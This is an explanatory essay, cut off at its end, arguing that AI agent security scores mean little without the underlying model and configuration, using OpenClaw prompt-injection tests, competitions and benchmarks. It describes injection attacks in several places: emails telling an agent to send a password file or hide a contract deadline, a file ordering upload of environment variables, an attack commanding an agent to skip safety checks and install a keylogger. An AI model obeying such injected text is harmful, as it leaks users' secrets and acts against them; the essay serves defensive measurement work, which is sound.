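# Why agent security results must report the underlying model and configuration

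## What does an agent security result measure?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading email, opening web pages or running commands. The software that runs the model in a loop is the agent's framework (researchers also call it a "harness" or "scaffold"). The language model that decides what the agent does is its underlying model, and many frameworks let the user choose almost any model. Agents can act on text written by strangers, so security researchers attack them and publish how often the attacks work. That figure is often reported with only the framework's name.

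In January 2026, the developer Lucas Valbuena ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, through an automated security scanner called ZeroLeaks. It scores agents from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*, OpenClaw scored 2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, 4 with OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In the Gemini run, 84% of attempts to extract confidential instructions succeeded, as did 91% of attempts to inject new ones.

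The figure that circulated was "2/100". The Decoder's own summary box and SecureMolt's guide *OpenClaw ZeroLeaks Audit* both give it without naming the model. The guide attributes the score to the framework's broad access to the host computer, unvetted add-ons and lack of isolation. These design weaknesses are real and make a successful attack more damaging, but they were presumably the same in all three runs, so they cannot explain why one model scored 39 and another 2.

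A month later, a different test of OpenClaw had the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant named Fiu an email address and access to a file of secrets, then invited the public to extract the secrets by email. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of added instructions telling it never to reveal the file and never to run commands or change its own files at a sender's request. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that after three days, 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails without success. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives a final count of about 6,000 attempts and no leak.

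The difference between the two results can't be credited to the model, because too much else differed. The ZeroLeaks scanner uses one model to write attacks and another to grade the answers, and ZeroLeaks describes attacks that build up over several turns and adapt to the defenses they meet. Most of Irarrázaval's attackers sent single emails and got no reply, so they could not learn from failure. The prompts also differed. ZeroLeaks' *Quick start* shows a scan that needs only the text of a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) and the name of a target model. If Valbuena ran it that way, OpenClaw's tools and permission checks did not affect the score.

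Irarrázaval's setup also gave the defender an advantage that few real inboxes would. In the forum discussion under hentrep's post *HackMyClaw* (2026), one commenter pointed out that the agent read many emails at once, so the clumsy attacks alerted it to the subtle ones. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise. Around the 500th email, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise.

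The 6,000 emails were not independent draws from one pool of attacks. If they had been, zero successes would put the success rate for that pool below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence (3 divided by 6,000), but that bound would still cover only the kinds of attack people happened to send. Willison likewise cautions that the failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. In March 2026, veganmosfet's *BrokenClaw Part 3* reported an email attack that made OpenClaw run the attacker's code, with the same underlying model, Opus 4.6.

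### One request through an agent

Following a single request shows what a test of this kind exercises. Suppose a user asks an OpenClaw assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to send a password file to an outside address. OpenClaw's documentation describes the order of events below in *Agent loop* and most of the protections in *Prompt injection*.

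1. The user's request arrives, and the framework looks up the session and the model to use. Anyone who can message the agent can put hostile text in at this point. A list of permitted senders is the obvious barrier.

2. The framework assembles a prompt from its own base instructions, descriptions of installed skills (add-on packages that teach the agent a task) and files from the user's workspace. OpenClaw also includes details such as the working directory, the sandbox settings and the name of the model. A malicious skill can enter here, and so can a memory file that an earlier attack altered. Controls on installation can keep out the skill.

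3. The model reads all of this as one stretch of text and decides what to do. In this case it calls the mail tool. If there is hostile text in the prompt already, resistance at this step depends on the model's training and on whatever the prompt tells it about attacks.

4. The framework receives the tool call and runs it, unless a rule stops it. A plugin can inspect the call and block it. The owner can switch a tool off, require a human's approval for commands, or confine tools to a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. These barriers can hold even when an attack has fooled the model.

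5. The mail tool returns the emails, and the attacker's line comes with them. OpenClaw can wrap outside content in markers that label it untrusted. It also strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. A cautious owner can have a second agent, one without tools, read the mail and pass on a summary.

6. The model reads the enlarged text and decides again. If it obeys the attacker, its next tool call sends the password file, and the barriers of step 4 are the last chance to stop it. Otherwise it writes the summary. The framework saves the transcript, so the hostile line may still be there when the session resumes.

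The underlying model controls steps 3 and 6, and the framework and its settings control the rest. At those two steps, injected text can do more than trigger an obviously bad command. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), it can change which tool the model picks, what values the model passes to the tool, and how the model interprets the results of earlier calls. OpenClaw's documentation accordingly tells owners to treat a strong model as the "first and cheapest layer" and to keep hard limits on anything they could not accept losing.

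### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In direct injection the attacker writes to the agent as its user, at step 1. In indirect injection the user is honest and the attacker's text arrives inside something the agent reads, usually at step 5. *AgentVisor* (2026) puts the distinction in symbols. Let an agent $\mathcal{A}$ choose its next action $T$ from the system instructions $I_{sys}$, the user's request $I_u$ and the retrieved content $C$:

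$$T = \mathcal{A}(I_{sys},\, I_u,\, C)$$

A direct attack adds a malicious instruction $\delta$ to the request, replacing $I_u$ with $I_u \oplus \delta$. An indirect attack leaves $I_u$ unchanged and replaces $C$ with $C \oplus \delta$. Irarrázaval's challenge was indirect by design, whereas a scanner that converses with its target attacks directly. The difference matters a lot in practice to the person under attack, because an indirect attacker need not be in contact with the agent when it runs, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses. The attacker can put the text on a web page beforehand.

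Not every instruction in outside content is an attack. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to act on the payment details it finds there. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats an instruction in external data as indirect injection only if the resulting action does not serve an objective the user authorized. Test designers have to decide which actions are authorized before they can count attacks, and they may decide differently from one test to another.

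### The rates and their formulas

Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately in order to find undesirable behavior. It once produced mainly descriptions of weaknesses. Now it often produces a number, most commonly the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks that met the success criterion}}{\text{attacks attempted}}$$

An attack success rate needs a definition of both an attempt and a success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, counts pairs of a user task, such as finding out how many appointments the user has today, and an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Its office environment has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 pairs, and its four environments together have 629. An attack succeeds if a program checks the final state of the environment and finds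 that the attacker's goal was met. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) counts complete runs instead. It runs 128 cases three times on each combination of model and framework, which makes 384 runs per combination, and a language model (GPT-5.4) judges each run.

Some studies report a defense rate in place of ASR:

$$\text{defense rate} = \frac{\text{attack scenarios blocked}}{\text{attack scenarios run}}$$

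*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tests OpenClaw on 47 attack scenarios. Wizwand's *Malicious Command Interception on OpenClaw 1.0* lists defense rates for the study that range from 17% to 83% across six models. A defense rate equals 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR) only if every scenario ends in either a block or a successful attack. If an agent crashes, or misunderstands the attacker and does something useless, one study may count the run as a defense and another may exclude it.

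For that reason ASR means little without a measure of whether the agent still does its job. Debenedetti and colleagues use two:

$$\text{benign utility} = \frac{\text{user tasks solved with no attack present}}{\text{user tasks run}}$$

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{\text{pairs with the user's task solved and no harmful side effect}}{\text{pairs run}}$$

An agent that ignores all email has an ASR of zero but is useless as a mail assistant. This problem arose in Irarrázaval's challenge, where the agent began skipping messages after a few hundred attacks and needed several restarts. The published tally lists zero leaks but includes no utility figure. High utility doesn't show that an agent is secure either. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, every combination completed at least 75% of the users' tasks, yet attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. They scored the user's task and the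 attacker's separately, so a single run could count as a success for both.

### A rate has five inputs

All of this can go into one expression. Write $M$ for the underlying model, $F$ for the framework, $C$ for the configuration, $A$ for the attack and $K$ for the counting rule. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = f(M, F, C, A, K)$$

Configuration here means everything that defines the tested system besides the names of the model and framework: versions, prompts, tools, permissions, reasoning and sampling settings, and safeguards. The attack includes the attacker's goal and knowledge, and whether the attacker can revise a failed attempt. The counting rule includes the definition of success, the judge, the unit counted and the number of attempts allowed per target.

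The expression extends a notation from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They write the system under test as $L(P; \phi)$, where $P$ is a prompt and $\phi$ stands for settings such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They pair it with a threat model that consists of the criteria for success, the distribution of attacker goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. Their running example is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and one symbol for the whole system is enough for that. For an agent, $L$ has to be split into model and framework because users can swap either one and keep the other.

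Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability of attack success, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. Comparing two estimates makes sense if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its own quantity well. A drug isn't shown to be better because its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year rate. Chouldechova and colleagues find that such mismatches are common in red teaming, and collecting more data does not fix them.

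The same model can look weak or strong for this reason. The result of 39 out of 100 was obtained with Opus 4.5. OpenClaw's documentation also cites a public attack competition in which 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An attack counted as successful in that competition only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The two figures don't contradict each other because only $M$ is the same in both.

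If one input is missing, the expression no longer gives a number. "OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100" specifies $F$ and, through the scanner's name, something about $A$ and $K$, but not $M$. In Valbuena's runs, the score ranged from 2 to 39 as $M$ varied, so a reader who runs OpenClaw on a fourth model learns very little from the 2. One commenter on the Hacker News thread did identify the model, reporting anecdotally that OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5 gave away secrets unprompted after losing track of whom it was talking to.

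A reader can't correct for an unreported input, such as the model, by adding or subtracting a standard amount, because the inputs interact. *SafeClawBench* compared OpenClaw with SecLaw, a slimmed-down variant with extra defenses. Switching to SecLaw cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 69% to 22%. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 20% on OpenClaw, so the same defenses had far fewer successful attacks to prevent, and the two-thirds reduction seen with GPT-5.4 does not hold for it.

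*Agent-Fence* (2026) argues that existing evaluations do not separate the effects of model capability, prompt quality and agent design, so nobody can tell which designs are themselves weak. Testers can separate these effects with a controlled experiment, changing one input and holding the other four constant. *Harness Matters* (2026) does this for frameworks, running six web agents across seven models so that a quirk of one model is not mistaken for a property of a framework. Bai and colleagues ran four of their six models on all three of their frameworks, so readers can compare different models on the same framework and different frameworks with the same model.

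## How much does the result change when only the model changes?

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran their 47 scenarios on OpenClaw six times over, changing only the underlying model and allowing up to three conversational turns per scenario. The defense rate was highest with Claude Opus 4.6, at 83.0%, and lowest with DeepSeek V3.2, at 17.0%. (Their abstract also gives 17% as the average defense rate against sandbox escapes. That is a separate figure that happens to match DeepSeek's.)

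Each scenario accounts for 2.1 percentage points, so the decimals overstate the test's precision. The table converts the rates to counts and adds 95% confidence intervals. Its last column shows how many of the remaining attacks an added approval layer stopped.

| Underlying model | Blocked, of 47 | Defense rate | 95% interval | Further blocks with approval layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 83.0% | 70–91% | 4 of 8 (50%) |
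| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 68.1% | 54–80% | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 48.9% | 35–63% | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 27.7% | 17–42% | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 23.4% | 14–37% | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 17.0% | 9–30% | 1 of 39 (3%) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better with small counts than the usual "plus or minus". For $x$ blocks in $n$ scenarios, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

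$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The calculation assumes that the 47 scenarios are a random sample of similar attacks, which is generous.

The top and bottom models differ by 66 points (95% interval roughly 47 to 77), far more than chance would explain. Most gaps between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance. A standard two-sample test gives p = 0.09 for Claude against Qwen and 0.06 for Qwen against GPT. GPT against Kimi is borderline, at 0.03 or 0.06 depending on whether one corrects for small counts, and Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable. As a rule of thumb, two models in this test must differ by more than about ten scenarios before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude clearly beats GPT, and Qwen clearly beats the bottom three.

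Because every model faced the same scenarios, a paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the results for each scenario. If Claude blocked everything that Qwen blocked and seven more, the paired p-value is 0.016. If Claude blocked nine scenarios that Qwen missed and Qwen blocked two that Claude missed, it is 0.065. Qwen probably did block some scenarios that Claude missed, since it had the best rate in one attack category. Shan and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so the intervals don't account for variation between runs of the same model.

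The scenarios limit what the ranking means. Only one of the 47 is an indirect injection. Most of the others are direct requests to do something risky, such as reading a system log outside the workspace or running a command with administrator rights, so the defense rate mostly measures how readily a model refuses its own user. A legitimate administrator might make some of these requests, such as listing the running processes. Shan and colleagues give no figure for ordinary tasks completed, so a model that refuses too much would do well in this ranking.

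In the single indirect case, the user asks for a summary of a file named "malicious_instruction.txt", which contains an instruction to upload the machine's environment variables. Claude and Qwen refused, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried it out. GPT's behavior differed between the runs with and without the approval layer.

### The same defense, a different benefit

The approval layer intercepts tool calls before they run. It allows commands on a list of safe operations, checks the rest against 35 patterns of risky behavior, and holds anything of medium risk or above until a human approves it. It stopped eight more attacks with GPT 5.3 Codex (33% of those not already stopped) and one more with DeepSeek (3%), a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001).

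Shan and colleagues conclude that models that are already moderately secure gain most from the layer. This is odd, because a fixed rule should stop the same command whichever model issues it, and DeepSeek left 39 attacks for the layer to catch. Perhaps the models worded their commands differently and the layer's patterns missed some wordings. Some of the "further blocks" may also be the model itself refusing on the second run, which would fit GPT's inconsistent behavior in the injection scenario. Whatever the cause, the benefit measured with GPT 5.3 Codex does not carry over to DeepSeek, just as SecLaw's benefit for GPT-5.4 did not carry over to Claude Opus 4.6.

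### A public competition with 13 models

The competition that OpenClaw's documentation cites for Opus 4.5 gives a much larger comparison, but only of indirect injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

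Each of the 41 scenarios begins partway through a conversation. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the assistant has fetched them. The attacker writes the body of one marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker sees the whole conversation so far and knows the exact tool call to aim for, which is more than most real attackers would know. The model then gets one turn, in which it can make several tool calls. In most scenarios, a program checks whether the harmful call happened, and a language model scores whether the reply to the user hides it. An attack has to pass both checks.

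Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attempts were not independent, so the uncertainty in each rate is larger than the half a point or less that these sample sizes would otherwise imply. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and the rates cover only 37 scenarios after Dziemian and colleagues set aside a pilot round. By scenario, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 (95% interval 22–51%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (91–100%). That gap is still well beyond chance, but it is less than threefold, compared with 17-fold by attempt.

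#### Did every model face the same effort?

The number of attempts differed across models because participants could switch models freely and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. This uneven effort is unlikely to explain the ranking. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled the aliases for each participant, so nobody could target a model by reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so extra attempts raised the number of successes and the total number of attempts roughly in proportion.

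Hiding the models' names doesn't stop participants from reusing an attack that worked. For several of the weaker models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes climb faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that participants had found an effective strategy and kept applying it. That would further raise a weak model's attack success rate even though the model was no weaker.

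Dziemian and colleagues removed this problem in a follow-up test by rerunning the same 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Opus was still the most resistant by a wide margin, but Gemini was no longer the least resistant. The sample leans toward attacks on weak models, since 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus. But those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. That asymmetry is hard to explain by uneven effort alone.

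Uneven effort can badly distort a comparison between models when attackers tune their attacks to only one of them. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by trial and error against GPT-5.6 Terra. Training raised its success rate against Terra within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. The same attacker reached only 7.3% against a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may be safer, but the researchers lacked the budget to train an attacker against it, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

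#### What CAISI concluded

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped design the analysis, so it is not an outside reviewer. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes that the models "differed sharply" in how many successful attacks participants found, and that the differences did not always follow capability. CAISI suggests that people choosing a model for an agent could use such comparisons to understand its risks.

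Capability seems to be a weak predictor of attack success, though the evidence is thin. Across the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3), but there were too few models to rule out a moderate relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's family, the more capable models did better, with attack success falling from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), calls model family "far more predictive" than capability. If a result omits the model, knowing that the tester used "a frontier model" doesn't narrow the rate down much.

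### An OpenClaw test in which the models barely differed

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for the same framework. Prompt injection succeeded 37% of the time with GPT-5.2, 35% with Llama-4-Maverick and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. The abstract calls these figures "injection mitigation success", which would make higher numbers better, but the results section reports them as attack success.

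A six-point spread is limited evidence against a large model effect, partly because it covers only three models. Among the six models that Shan and colleagues tested, Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek had a spread of 11 points. Someone who tested only those three might have concluded that the model hardly matters. No model appears in both studies, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

The measurements differ too. Jamshidi and colleagues used predefined attacks and counted a success when a numerical score of the agent's privileges rose past a threshold. One of their example attacks bluntly orders the agent to ignore its safety checks and install a keylogger. They also report a 24% compromise rate for OpenClaw with a single agent, which is lower than the rate for any of the three models, and they don't explain the difference.

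How much the added controls helped also depended on the model. They cut the attack success rate to 28% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Llama-4-Maverick and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. They stopped about a quarter of the previously successful attacks on GPT-5.2 and well over a third of those on the other two.

### The models of autumn 2026

Newer models still differ widely. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, compared 22 models on office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, all at medium reasoning effort. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time with Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% with Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% with Grok 4.5. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models, which is a reason to distrust the absolute rates more than the ranking.

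The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon (±2.2 points) and GPT-6 Astra (±3.8) overlap. The published percentages all fit whole counts out of 210, which would be 42 cases run five times each. If so, the stated intervals are too narrow, because five runs of one case provide less information than five separate cases.

PromptArmor's rates also differed widely between versions of the same model family, so knowing the family would not have been much help in predicting them. Grok fell from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7, while Moonshot's Kimi rose from 31.4% for K3 to 50.0% for K3.1 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), another comparison on indirect injection, likewise found no steady improvement with newer or more capable models. Its rates were 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4%,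 but it became considerably less useful under attack, with its score on the users' tasks dropping from 75.0% to 52.6%.

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in one framework on finance, law and consulting tasks, in workspaces of 115 to 328 files. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 8%, followed by Sonnet 5 with 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best on the tasks themselves, had a rate of 33%. In many of these tests, the attack can succeed only if the agent opens the planted file. A model can therefore get a low rate by recognizing the attack or by reading fewer files, so Yang and colleagues record exposure separately.

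### When the choice of model matters most

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing these studies, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The odds ratio avoids this. For two models with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

An odds ratio of 20 separates 1% from 17%, 20% from 83%, and 90% from 99.4%. So the same underlying difference between two models can look small or very large, depending on how strong the attacks are.

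| Study | Models or settings | Lowest and highest attack success | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues (attacks not blocked) | 6 | 17.0%, 83.0% | 66 | 24 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | 0.5%, 8.5% | 8 | 18 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | 3 | 31%, 37% | 6 | 1.3 |
| PromptArmor | 22 | 2.4%, 91.4% | 89 | over 400 |

By this measure, the 66-point gap on OpenClaw and the 8-point gap in the competition are about the same size. The comparison is rough, because the highest and lowest of 22 models tend to lie further apart than those of three, and chance exaggerates the extremes. Still, if a reader knows only that someone tested a framework with some current model, the odds of a successful attack could be off by a factor of ten or more.

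Changing the model makes little difference to the success rate when an attack works on nearly every model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports indirect injection against coding agents that act in the physical world. The success rate ranged only from 81.8% to 90.9% across five settings: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Those percentages would fit nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the lowest and highest rates may differ by only one successful attack. All the models came from one developer.

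Some attacks give the model little reason to refuse. In one group of tests by Yang and colleagues, the user tells the agent to run a script without knowing that an attacker has replaced it. These attacks succeeded 81–84% of the time on average, but an average can hide a model that resists most of them. If the 8% success rate against Opus 5 covers all 180 of its test cases, about 14 attacks on it succeeded in total, so fewer than a quarter of the 60 script attacks could have succeeded.

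Weak attacks can also hide differences between models. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against conventional attacks and attacks with subtler goals, such as moving a workshop's starting time from 10 to 11 in an otherwise correct announcement. On language tasks without tools, the subtler attacks that sought a wrong answer had success rates 9 to 36 percentage points higher than the conventional ones, depending on the model. The ranking of the models also depended on whether the attacker wanted a wrong answer or a harmful one. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate was 3.2% for conventional attacks and 36.7% for those that sought a wrong answer.

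## How much does it change when the model stays and the framework changes?

To measure how much a framework changes the attack success rate, testers have to run the same model against the same attacks in at least two frameworks.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in both the OpenAI Agents SDK (OpenAI's toolkit for building agents) and OpenClaw. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and prepared 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct attacks across 14 domains. After each run, a program checks the simulated service to see whether the attacker's goal was met, such as making an unauthorized payment. Moving GPT-5.2 from the OpenAI Agents SDK to OpenClaw lowered the success rate of indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%, and of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%.

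The full set of results forms a grid. Each entry gives the indirect rate, then the direct rate, in percent.

| Underlying model | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 17.7 / 28.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 / 51.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7 / 58.8 | 35.6 / 38.6 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5 / 46.5 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 41.7 / 59.6 | – | – |
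| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 25.2 / 26.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 55.7 / 47.9 |

Twenty of the 28 cells are empty. Only the GPT-5.2 row has two entries, so GPT-5.2 is the only model that can be compared across frameworks.

The grid doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the framework "plays a dominant role" in robustness for most of the agents they tested. With OpenClaw fixed, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cuts the indirect rate by 17.9 points, more than the 11.1-point improvement from changing GPT-5.2's framework. For direct attacks, the framework change makes a difference of 20.2 points and the same model swap only 9.7, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw is 30.7. Chen and colleagues also tuned the attacks against the OpenAI Agents SDK, which may explain part of that framework's disadvantage.

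The 11.1-point difference is an average, and few domains are close to it. The overall figures match the plain mean of the 14 domain rates, so each domain counts equally, however many tasks it contains. For GPT-5.2, the move to OpenClaw cut the indirect rate from 63.1% to 26.1% in office workflows and from 44.3% to 20.0% in file management. The rate changed by about one point in the legal, telecom and medical domains, and it rose from 24.8% to 27.6% in the browser domain.

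Some of the improvement may also come from the agent doing less. Chen and colleagues put the loss of usefulness at about 2%, since GPT-5.2 completed 80.5% of ordinary tasks on the OpenAI Agents SDK and 78.5% on OpenClaw. In office workflows, where security improved most, completion fell from 76.4% to 61.0%. File management is better evidence for OpenClaw, because the attack rate there more than halved while completion fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 78.6%.

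Chen and colleagues conjecture that differences between frameworks may come from how they handle tool calls. GPT models on the OpenAI Agents SDK often carried out a harmful action and only then refused, as did Gemini 3 Pro on Google ADK (Google's Agent Development Kit). Both frameworks favor sending several tool calls in one batch, which gives the model no chance to reconsider between them. OpenClaw and Claude Code run the calls one by one. Switching batching on and off within one framework would test the conjecture.

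### Google ADK or Gemini 3 Pro?

Chen and colleagues also describe Google ADK as the most vulnerable framework to indirect attacks, at 55.7%. But they ran Google ADK only with Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro only on Google ADK. This is confounding: two possible causes always occur together, so the data cannot separate them. In the simplest model, a measured rate is the sum of a baseline $\mu$, a contribution $\alpha$ from the model and a contribution $\beta$ from the framework:

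$$\mu + \alpha_{\text{Gemini 3 Pro}} + \beta_{\text{Google ADK}} = 55.7$$

This equation holds if the framework is unusually weak and the model is ordinary, or the reverse. Running ten times as many attacks would make the 55.7 more precise but would not show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the framework. Testing one more combination would help, such as GPT-5.2 on Google ADK or Gemini 3 Pro on OpenClaw. A later Gemini model did poorly on OpenClaw in the six-model test by Shan and colleagues, which is weak evidence that the model is at least partly responsible. Claude Code ranked as the most robust framework against direct attacks, but it ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model's effect can't be separated from the framework's there either.

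The same confusion affects Chen and colleagues' inference that OpenClaw has stronger safeguards against outside plugins. They base it on attacks placed in tool descriptions, which succeeded 21.1% of the time on OpenClaw and 63.4% on Google ADK. But the 21.1% is for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw's rate was 63.8%, no better than Google ADK's. The fair comparison is again between frameworks running GPT-5.2, where the attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time on OpenClaw and 50.1% on the OpenAI Agents SDK, a much smaller advantage for OpenClaw.

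### One model on three frameworks

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 cases set in realistic workplaces, such as a law office or a company's treasury. A simulated user talks to the agent for 64 turns. Late in the conversation, the agent meets hostile content in a skill file, an email from a colleague or a web page. The user then asks for reports and email drafts, which give the agent plenty of chances to leak a secret or pass on a false account number. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

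On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.6 on two other frameworks: the lightweight agent Nanobot and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw.

| Framework, all with Sonnet 4.6 | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
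| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Skill files were the most dangerous channel for all five models on OpenClaw, but email overtook them on Nanobot. Wei and colleagues feature this reversal on their project page, along with the 8.6-point spread in the overall rate.

Both findings are less certain than they look, because some of the Nanobot and NemoClaw rates don't match the benchmark's size. It has 40 cases per channel, so every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%. OpenClaw's rates are, but Nanobot's 33.3% and NemoClaw's 58.3% and 20.8% are not. All the Nanobot and NemoClaw rates would fit 24 cases per channel, with 12, 15 and 8 successes for Nanobot and 14, 14 and 5 for NemoClaw. The overall rates would then be 35 and 33 out of 72.

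An innocent alternative is that Wei and colleagues counted single runs on these two frameworks instead of majority outcomes, which would give 120 runs per channel. All six counts would then be multiples of five only by coincidence, and the odds against that are about 15,000 to 1. However, the stated total of 2,520 runs is exactly what seven combinations, 120 cases and three repeats would produce. The published numbers therefore conflict, and the frameworks may have faced different sets of cases. That could matter a lot, because attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in the software-operations setting as in the law office.

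Even if the cases matched, the differences between frameworks could be due to chance. Comparing 48 of 120 with 35 of 72 gives p = 0.24. The reversal between email and skill files comes from a difference of four cases on OpenClaw and three on Nanobot (p = 0.21 for the change between frameworks). But the 35-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw is far too large to be due to chance.

NemoClaw adds network controls and file isolation to OpenClaw, but its measured attack success rate was no lower than OpenClaw's. In many of these cases, the attack succeeds when a secret appears in a document the user asked for, and restricting the agent's network access doesn't prevent that.

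A framework could still change these rates through the conversation history it keeps. In eight of the financial cases, Wei and colleagues shortened the conversation from 64 turns to 10, and the rate for Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77.5% to 50.0%. A framework that trims or summarizes old messages might have a similar effect, but Wei and colleagues did not test that.

### The same model in OpenClaw and KimiClaw

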